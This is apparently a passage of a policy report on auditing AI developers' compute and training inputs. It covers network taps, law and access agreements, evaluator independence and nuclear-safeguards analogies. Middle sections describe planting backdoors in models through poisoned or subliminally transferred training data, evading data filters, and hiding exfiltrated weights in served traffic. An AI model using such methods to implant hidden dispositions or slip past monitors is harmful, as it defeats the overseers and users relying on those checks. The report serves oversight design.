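So far, the auditor has relied on the developer to report what its machines loaded. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, could provide a separate record. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer kept the original data.

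Later, the auditor would choose hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the computation and check that it gave the same hash. The device would also overwrite spare fields in the traffic and even out its timing, because someone could hide messages in either. Optical splitters would let the developer and the auditor watch each other's equipment, so they would not need a chip both trusted.

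The main estimated cost is storage. A site with 100,000 Nvidia chips serving customers would produce about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. Storing it on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. The real cost could be much lower, because the estimate is deliberately based on wasteful handling, such as a separate 200-byte wrapper for every token.

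The design depends on physical monitoring to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the site. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet validated it on real equipment. They place undeclared compute "fully outside" their scope, because a tap can record traffic only at a site the auditor knows about.

Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop the results of hidden work from leaving a declared data centre, whereas an auditor guarding the model cares more about what comes in. The device also hashes incoming traffic, but they do not try to remove messages hidden in it. The device would give the auditor a record of what arrived but would not block a harmful file.

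The cost of taps depends on where they are installed. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the hardware for the outer connections of a site like Colossus 1 would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the site's estimated $9.3 billion cost, even with capacity for 100 times the traffic Cankaya expects. Taps on the storage network would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost, or roughly $28 million to $47 million, and taps on the optical links between the chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5%.

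Storage taps would probably be the best value for tracing a model's origins, because they could show which datasets the chips read and which checkpoints they loaded or saved. Cankaya is still unsure whether splitting the light in some cables would leave enough for the network to work. Taps between groups of chips can also miss a great deal, because some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips and an entire training run could take place inside one.

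### Why the size of a transfer reveals little

Copied weights can be hard to spot among a developer's ordinary transfers, and the results sent back from a hidden run can be far smaller. The table shows how long different results would take to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, assuming about four bytes of text per token.

| What arrives | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
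| A full model with a trillion one-byte weights | 1 terabyte | 800 seconds |
| An add-on to the weights | 2 gigabytes | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 million tokens of training text | About 40 megabytes | 0.03 seconds |
| 287,000 tokens of training text | About 1.1 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |

The last row comes from research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

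An alarm for large transfers might catch the full model on a quiet connection, but it would be useless against the training text.

Volume limits are more useful for keeping weights in. On a training cluster that serves no customers, capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second would make the one-terabyte transfer take more than nine days. A cluster that serves customers cannot have such a low cap, and its answers can carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the answers from 200,000 chips could carry 40 megabits a second past the checks, enough to take out a terabyte in under three days.

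The auditor should check the identity of incoming files rather than their size. If the training system refuses any file whose hash is not in the register, it will stop an unregistered file of 40 megabytes as reliably as one of a terabyte. The developer then has to decide which files to register.

### Training data with a hidden disposition

Reading a dataset may not reveal what it will teach a model. In a 2025 experiment (summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession too, although the data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

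A serious objection to checking what enters the model is that someone could fine-tune a copy on undeclared compute, then train the original on data the copy wrote. That data could transfer a disposition that no one reading it would detect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors as well as preferences this way.

The effect does not always carry over between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences by training Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on numbers from OLMo, an open model from a different family, and then doing the reverse. None of the preferences carried over in either direction. For example, Qwen chose dogs in 10.1% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo that preferred dogs, and in 5.2% afterward.

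Transfer is also uneven between models from the same family. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of the new fine-tuning tasks it tested. But when the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and one for giraffes never did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with small add-ons. That might make full fine-tuning safer, but the effect also appeared in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

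The need for a shared base model offers little protection here, because a secretly fine-tuned copy has the same base as the original. It offers more protection against outsiders, though perhaps not much more. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that crossed between model families and survived all 11 data-level defences tested. The paper recommends combining records of the data's origin with audits of the trained model.

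A developer can refuse a dataset without understanding it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data. Forethought would take extra care with data created partway through training, and accept it only if the developer had tracked and vetted its origin. Under such a rule, the developer would reject numbers from a private account, however harmless they looked.

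Someone could falsely label the numbers as the output of an approved model given an ordinary prompt. If the register holds the prompt, the settings and the exact weights, the auditor can check the label by rerunning the approved model and comparing the results, as when checking answers to customers. A secretly trained copy, or the same model with a hidden instruction, would be unlikely to write exactly the same text. This check would not show how somebody chose which outputs to keep, so the developer should also record the selection rule.

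Text from people and the web is harder to check, because there is no model to rerun and knowing where text came from doesn't show that it is safe. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek R1 trained on that text and learned to drop its safety rules in response to certain prompts. A record of every web address would have included those repositories without showing that the text in them was malicious.

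Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If an attacker needs to get 287,000 poisoned tokens through, they must supply 287 million, which is only about 0.0003% of the training data. An attacker with undeclared compute could also practise against a copy of the filter, so Forethought suggests that developers might need to keep the filter's details secret.

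Auditors therefore still need to test the finished model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a test that identifies acquired traits directly from the add-on to the weights, without access to the training data. An auditor could use it on any add-on trained on text of doubtful origin.

### What the auditor still has to list

An auditor who checks what enters the model also needs complete lists of the servers that answer users, the routes by which weights or data can reach the model, and the other models that wrote data or gave scores during training. These lists should be much shorter than a list of all reachable compute, and the developer controls most of what belongs on them.

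The auditor can test the list of servers from outside. They could send requests through ordinary customer accounts, in different countries and through each cloud company that offers the model, then ask which server answered each one. An answer that does not appear in any declared server's log would point to a server missing from the list.

Every reward model, filter model and data-writing model also needs its own chain of checkpoints, because a hidden disposition in one of them could pass to the model that users see. Some chains will have no documented beginning. For example, a developer that built its reward model from another company's published weights can prove which file it downloaded, but not how that company trained the original model.

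A gap in a chain can also narrow the search for undeclared compute. If nobody can explain how one checkpoint became another between 3 and 24 March, the auditor can start with the accounts active in those three weeks and the people who could have replaced the file.

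## What do current laws and access agreements let an auditor see and ask?

An auditor needs permission for most of this work. Unless a law or contract requires them to cooperate, a developer can refuse to export its account lists and a cloud provider can ignore the auditor's requests. California's AI safety law and the European rules do not require developers to list their clusters and cloud accounts. The outside evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that let each company refuse requests for more access.

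### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party.

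That definition includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, so it would suit a group-wide audit, but the law uses it to add up revenue and doesn't require the developer to report on machines its affiliates own. Resellers, contractors and university partners are not normally affiliates.

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model all count towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. The rule does little to expose a hidden run, because the 6 × 10^19 FLOP example used earlier is 0.00006% of the threshold. A developer already over the threshold has no reason under this rule to count another run that small.

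Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders, and how they use third parties to assess risks. A developer could describe all this accurately without saying where the weights are. It can redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor with a contractual right to that text could see what the developer redacted.

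Finding a hidden run would not necessarily trigger a report to the state, because under SB 53 unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's definitions, including the revenue test and the treatment of fine-tuning. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York has also opened a register of large developers, which lists the companies but not their compute.

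Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state. If the audit tests whether a developer followed its own published framework, a developer that never promised to keep a compute inventory can't fail for lacking one. Developers could close that gap by voluntarily adding that promise to their frameworks. In California, a false statement about following the framework would then carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

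President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. If a chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, that threshold is about 100,000 chips, so a 20-chip cluster would have been about 5,000 times too small to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### European rules

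The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act has no equivalent of California's affiliate test, so a sister company that only owns the cluster is not a provider. Providers must document the compute and time used for training, and the European Commission can request the documents.

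The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain what to count. The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A provider can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The training run uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The guidelines accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure, which here permits an error of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 100,000 times the hidden run. A provider needs to know its chip count for this calculation, but it does not have to name the clusters or accounts the chips belonged to.

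Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A contractor's fine-tuning run would fall far below that, so the contractor would have no documentation duty of its own.

The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more useful because its safety and security chapter calls for signatories with systemic-risk models to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. It also calls for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. This is close to the earlier suggestion that an audit should follow the weights, and an auditor could compare the registry with the compute register line by line.

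The registry is limited as evidence because signatories may use other security measures that achieve the same goal, and nobody has to publish it. It would also omit any copy the alerts missed. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, request information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Such an expert could probably obtain the registry with the Commission's help, but an auditor hired by the developer would need the developer's consent.

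### Access by agreement

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". It cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as evaluators.

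Six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

Whether employee-like access is enough for a compute audit depends on which employee's access the auditor gets. A research engineer can probably read job logs and talk to colleagues, but usually can't open the purchase ledger, read a lease or list every company account at a cloud provider. To build an inventory, an auditor would also need the access of someone in finance and of a senior cloud administrator.

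OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the announcement offers assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

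| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | A limit that would matter in a compute audit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers one selected run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, over four months | It cannot freely publish what staff say |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
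| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

These are assessments of models and safeguards, so it was reasonable for the evaluators not to ask for cloud bills, but the published terms would not support a compute audit. The resources OpenAI listed do not include billing records, and Transluce's terms mention neither subsidiaries nor a right to contact suppliers. METR's first phase starts from a run OpenAI has already identified, so it would not include a search for undeclared runs.

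Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are useful terms for a compute auditor to copy, because readers who know that the developer refused a request for invoices can take that into account when judging the inventory.

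Access agreements commonly give the developer time to fix findings before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this term. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. Copying the term unchanged would be dangerous, though, because if the finding is an unlisted cloud account, someone could use the delay to delete what is in it. The auditor should secure copies of the account's logs and stored files before telling the developer's management about it.

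Developers can also narrow or refuse voluntary access. By early December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

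### Redaction and the case for secrecy

From 12 August to 29 October, under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

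That last finding shows that an outside evaluator can reach a conclusion about a developer's compute without publishing the figures. But the conclusion is about a trend, so a hidden run of 42 chip-hours or an unlisted, little-used cluster would not visibly change it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could check very little of the reasoning. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

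A committee of the British Parliament asked for METR's full report on Anthropic. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a copy by 11 December.

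Byrne's distinction matters for compute, which Anthropic gives as an example of commercially sensitive information. Public filings already give the total value of many contracts, but a record of how many chips went into each model, and when, could help a competitor work out what Anthropic had learned and what it planned to release. A list of every place that holds the weights would also help a thief. These are good reasons not to publish an inventory, but an auditor can still read it in confidence.

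A public report on completeness needs few of the sensitive details. It could state, for instance, that the auditor wrote to 60 suppliers, that 57 replied, and that two accounts remained unexplained at the end. It could also name any part of the corporate group that the auditor could not examine. This information would help customers judge how far to trust the result and would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

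Confidentiality is harder to manage when one evaluator works for rivals. METR is examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, and anyone who saw both companies' compute records would know things about each that the other would want to know. OpenAI's protocols have headings for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A compute auditor could also use separate teams, as accounting firms do when their clients compete.

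Someone other than the auditor should see the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That would work well if an engineer were responsible for the hidden run, but if a director or senior executive were the suspect, the full report would need to go to a regulator.

### Doubts about the evaluators

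Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too weak an evaluator to matter because it has too few staff, it is not meaningfully independent, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

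The METR report is some evidence against the harsher version of this criticism, because METR published a finding that Anthropic calls serious and disclosed how much Anthropic had removed. But auditors' personal integrity does not give them legal powers, and the point about staffing is hard to dismiss for a compute audit. Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to suppliers, and six people could not trace many of those contracts to individual accounts while also assessing the models.

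Accenture has far more staff, but it earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's product. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its people on Claude and set up a business group around it (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but American rules generally bar a financial auditor from having a direct business relationship of this kind with a company it audits.

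A similar question applies to Goodfire, the fourth assessor at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, although he welcomes the help it will give OpenAI. He also says the programme as a whole does not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers share that view, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

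A developer's financial influence over an auditor is easier to deal with than its control over access. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute, equipment and workspace. That removes one incentive to be lenient, but OpenAI still approves the staff who take part. A compute auditor could accept security screening but require the developer to give a written reason for each rejection, so that it can't quietly exclude, for example, the only team member who understands cloud billing.

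### Evidence from staff

People sometimes know about a cluster that is missing from the records. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For one review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions.

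The company decides who answers an auditor's written questions, and the head of infrastructure will probably describe the official clusters. The auditor should therefore also interview people chosen from the staff directory, including purchasing clerks, cloud administrators, contractors and people who have recently left. An engineer can easily answer no to "Do you know of any undeclared compute?", so it is better to ask where their team got chips the last time it needed some in a hurry. The auditor can then check whether that supplier is in the register.

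An auditor may be unable to publish what a developer's staff tell it. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to that information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Requiring corroboration is reasonable, but the auditor needs access to records that can provide it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team rented 16 chips in March, which the company hadn't disclosed. An auditor who can see invoices can confirm the rental in an afternoon, while one who can't has to ask the company to confirm what it left out.

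The value of a signed statement from executives, like the related-party statements described earlier, depends on its wording. An executive can sign "We are not aware of any other compute" without asking anyone. In a stronger version, the executive would confirm that the heads of research, finance, security and each group company had searched their own records and signed for the results. The executive could still be mistaken, but the auditor would know who had failed to search their records.

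The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 may not cover an employee who reports an unlisted cloud account. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a purchasing clerk who notices an odd cloud bill may not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An unlisted account might not be grounds for either belief. The Act defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

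The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list a private evaluator such as METR. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations made to the authorities or within the company. Someone who told an outside auditor about a missing cluster could therefore be taking a risk.

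A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff might worry. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he had been told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

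The public accounts do not establish who is right. A company can legitimately object to how someone shared information, even with an evaluator it has approved. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. The immediate problem for an auditor is that employees may now hesitate to answer questions. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

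An access agreement can reduce that uncertainty. The developer could tell all staff in writing that they may answer the named auditors' questions about compute through an agreed channel without breaching their confidentiality duties. The agreement would bind the auditors to confidentiality too. The developer would give up little, because the protection would not cover an employee who sent the same material to a journalist.

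### Terms for a compute inventory

A contract or law designed for this purpose would need at least four terms that the current arrangements lack or contain only in part.

1. Group-wide scope. The agreement should cover the developer and every affiliate, using California's definition, together with any other company that supplied compute to them or held the weights during the audit period. The parent company should sign it too.
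2. A right to contact suppliers. The developer should sign the general authorisation described earlier, covering any supplier the auditor chooses. Contracts with resellers, hosts and contractors should require them to answer and to keep their logs for an agreed time.
3. Notice of new capacity. The developer should report reserved capacity when it signs the contract, and any other new account before weights go there. It should report closures too.
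4. A duty to publish any limit on scope. The report should list each entity, site, supplier or record that the auditor asked for and did not get, with the developer's reason.

The second term will meet the most resistance. Anthropic's contracts with its three main cloud providers run until 2033 or later, and each provider would have to agree to an amendment. A small reseller that wants the business will probably accept a new clause, but Amazon or Google may insist on its own standard procedure. An auditor could accept that procedure if it includes a search for accounts the developer has not named.

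Setting a minimum account size for notice would defeat its purpose. A developer that buys billions of dollars of short-term capacity in a quarter may open accounts every day, but the purchasing or login system could report most of them automatically with little effort. The auditor could treat late notice as a finding in itself. Otherwise, a developer could wait until the auditor found an account before adding it to the register, then call the delay a clerical error.

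The fourth term is the easiest to adopt, and existing agreements already contain parts of it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. But these are permissions, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may use them sparingly. A duty to disclose would remove that choice, and it should survive the end of the contract, since a developer could otherwise dismiss an auditor who was about to report a refusal. When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must promptly disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who then states whether it agrees with that account.

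A contract can bind only the companies that sign it. A law could require a parent company or a domestic cloud provider to answer the auditor, and could punish false answers, but it would have less power over a data centre abroad. To reach foreign suppliers, lawmakers could forbid the developer to place weights with any company that has not agreed to answer the auditor. That rule would not stop an employee from secretly copying the weights to a private account.

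## How sure can an auditor be that nothing is missing?

An auditor who has finished the register still has to decide how firmly to state that it is complete. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this question the longest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to make sure that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it.

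### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors compare a facility's books with the country's reports, count and measure the nuclear material, seal containers and leave cameras running. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Arms Control Association) explains that for about 20 years they did this one facility at a time. They looked for undeclared production at declared facilities but did not search the rest of the country.

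After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. They found thirty sites of nuclear activity, according to the Washington Institute, but Iraq had declared only one as holding nuclear material. Australia's foreign ministry notes that major parts of the programme were far from any declared site, so the traditional checks would probably never have found them. Other work went on at declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter. At an IAEA board meeting that year, Australia's delegate said Iraq had produced and separated plutonium inside facilities under safeguards.

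Iraq had therefore exploited both of the gaps described at the start of this report, by doing undeclared work at declared sites and by running undeclared sites. More accurate checks of the declared material would not have revealed the undeclared sites. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but according to an IAEA account of the first inspections, no hard information was available, and national governments held what little information there was.

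In February 1992 the agency's board confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. That required new powers, as the IAEA (2007) explains in a history of its inspections. Many of them are in the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text the board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must:

- provide information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste;
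- let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice;
- declare related research, even if it involves no nuclear material;
- report the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment;
- let inspectors take environmental samples in more places.

The IAEA limits its conclusions to what its access can support. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. For another 61, it concluded this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 countries whose older agreements gave it too little authority. The first figure was still 75 in 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

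### How the agency checked South Africa

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory that October. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team tested whether the inventory was complete. The team rejected the first set of records as insufficient and obtained accounts, operating records and electricity data for the plant that had made highly enriched uranium. Many of the records dated from the mid-1970s and had survived by luck, since the rules required countries to keep them for only five years.

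The main test was a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in a bomb:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses

If more uranium went into an enrichment plant than its records account for, the plant may have made enriched uranium that nobody declared. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found an apparent discrepancy at each of South Africa's two enrichment plants. One likely reason was that managers at the first plant had not measured the depleted uranium carefully, because it was worth little. That plant's electricity use and operating logs were consistent with its declared production. The team also chose some of the sites it visited, including Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. The IAEA disclosed that South Africa had withheld shipping documents to keep its suppliers'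 identities secret. It concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. It had completed six and begun a seventh, then dismantled them and returned the enriched uranium to its civilian stock days before the safeguards agreement took effect. So the inventory could have been complete even though the country had concealed the material's earlier use. The team had found no evidence of nuclear tests at Vastrap. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s and then abandoned the site.

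A compute auditor could make the same mistake by asking only what compute the developer has now. The developer may have trained part of the model last year on a cluster it has since returned to its owner, so the register has to cover the whole period of the model's development.

After the announcement, the agency examined the weapons programme as well. By then its team had reviewed many thousands of operating records and reduced the first plant's discrepancy enough to call the balance consistent. It left the second plant's discrepancy for later. It also reported that nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because staff considered it an ordinary metal of little value. A developer might similarly neglect records of small chip rentals because staff consider them unimportant.

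South Africa cooperated throughout these checks, but according to Minty, its representative on the agency's board, the agency took nearly 18 years to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. An AI auditor would have months at most before the next model came out.

### Where the comparison fails

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that compute is a promising thing to verify because it is physical, countable and concentrated. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The argument works for large training runs, but the board warns that developers could evade some checks by renting data centre capacity in another country.

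Nuclear work leaves particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with cotton cloth. A rented chip keeps no comparable trace of a training job, and the provider may have rented it to several other customers by the time an auditor asks about it. An unexplained chip-hour is also less alarming than an unexplained gram of highly enriched uranium, because chips have many more ordinary uses.

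Uranium also lasts, so inspectors could weigh what remained in South Africa years later and compare it with the records. A chip-hour can't be measured after it has been used, so if the log is missing too, the auditor has nothing to measure.

The model's weights resemble enriched uranium more closely, because few people have them and a hidden run needs them. But copying weights doesn't leave a shortage the way stealing uranium does, so the auditor has to rely on a record of the copying.

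### What a clean result is worth

If an audit would catch 95% of hidden runs on declared clusters and 20% of those on undeclared ones, its overall detection rate is about 20% by Baker and colleagues' weak-link argument, because someone who knew the rates would use an undeclared cluster. Someone who didn't know them and chose between the two at random would face an average detection rate of 57.5%, so auditors have a reason not to tell the developer's staff which checks are weak.

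Baker and colleagues add that splitting a violation between routes could make detection either more or less likely. If each half were as easy to find as the whole, and the checks were independent, the audit would catch at least one half 96% of the time. If halving the run cut the two detection rates to 10% and 5%, the audit would catch at least one half about 15% of the time, and splitting would help the violator avoid detection.

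These percentages are the chance of finding a hidden run if there is one. How likely it is that one remains after a clean audit also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose the auditor started with a 10% suspicion that the developer had an undeclared account used for training. If the audit had a 20% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the suspicion only slightly:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%

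With a 95% chance of detection, the same calculation gives 0.6%.

Adding checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of hidden accounts will together miss 6.4% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if all three rely on the same ledger, deleting a payment from it can hide an account from all of them. If the checks always succeed or fail together, they still miss 40%.

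Most audits will fall in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone has altered the ledger, which defeats all three checks, and that each check catches 80% of hidden accounts when the ledger is unaltered. Each check still catches 60% overall, but the chance that all three miss a given account is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008, or about 26%. A fourth check of the same kind would lower that chance by less than one percentage point.

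To judge whether two checks are independent, the auditor can ask whether one person could defeat both. A search of payments and an interview with the finance team both depend on the ledger, while the security team's log of copied weights does not. Even so, that log and a cloud provider's reply could both fail if an employee carried the weights out on a drive to a provider nobody had thought to ask.

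All these detection rates are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for a compute audit. An auditor should therefore be wary of publishing a single percentage for completeness.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors have standard ways to express limited knowledge. To give reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the register is accurate in all material respects." To give limited assurance, they do less work and make a negative statement, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the register is inaccurate." The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, the main international standard for assurance work outside financial auditing, covers both. American accountants call reasonable-assurance work an examination and limited-assurance work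 a review, according to CAMICO, which insures accountants.

A scope limitation arises when the auditor cannot get the evidence needed to support a conclusion. If the gap is important but contained, the auditor qualifies the conclusion with the words "except for". If it could affect the whole result, the auditor declines to give one.

The IAEA has this problem in Iran. In early 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle activity near tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Inspectors asked for access because they could not determine from the images whether the uranium was still there. In November, Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Even if that reason is good, the inspectors still lack the evidence.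 Likewise, a developer may have a good reason to keep an auditor out of a subsidiary, but the auditor then can't vouch for the subsidiary.

### What counts as material?

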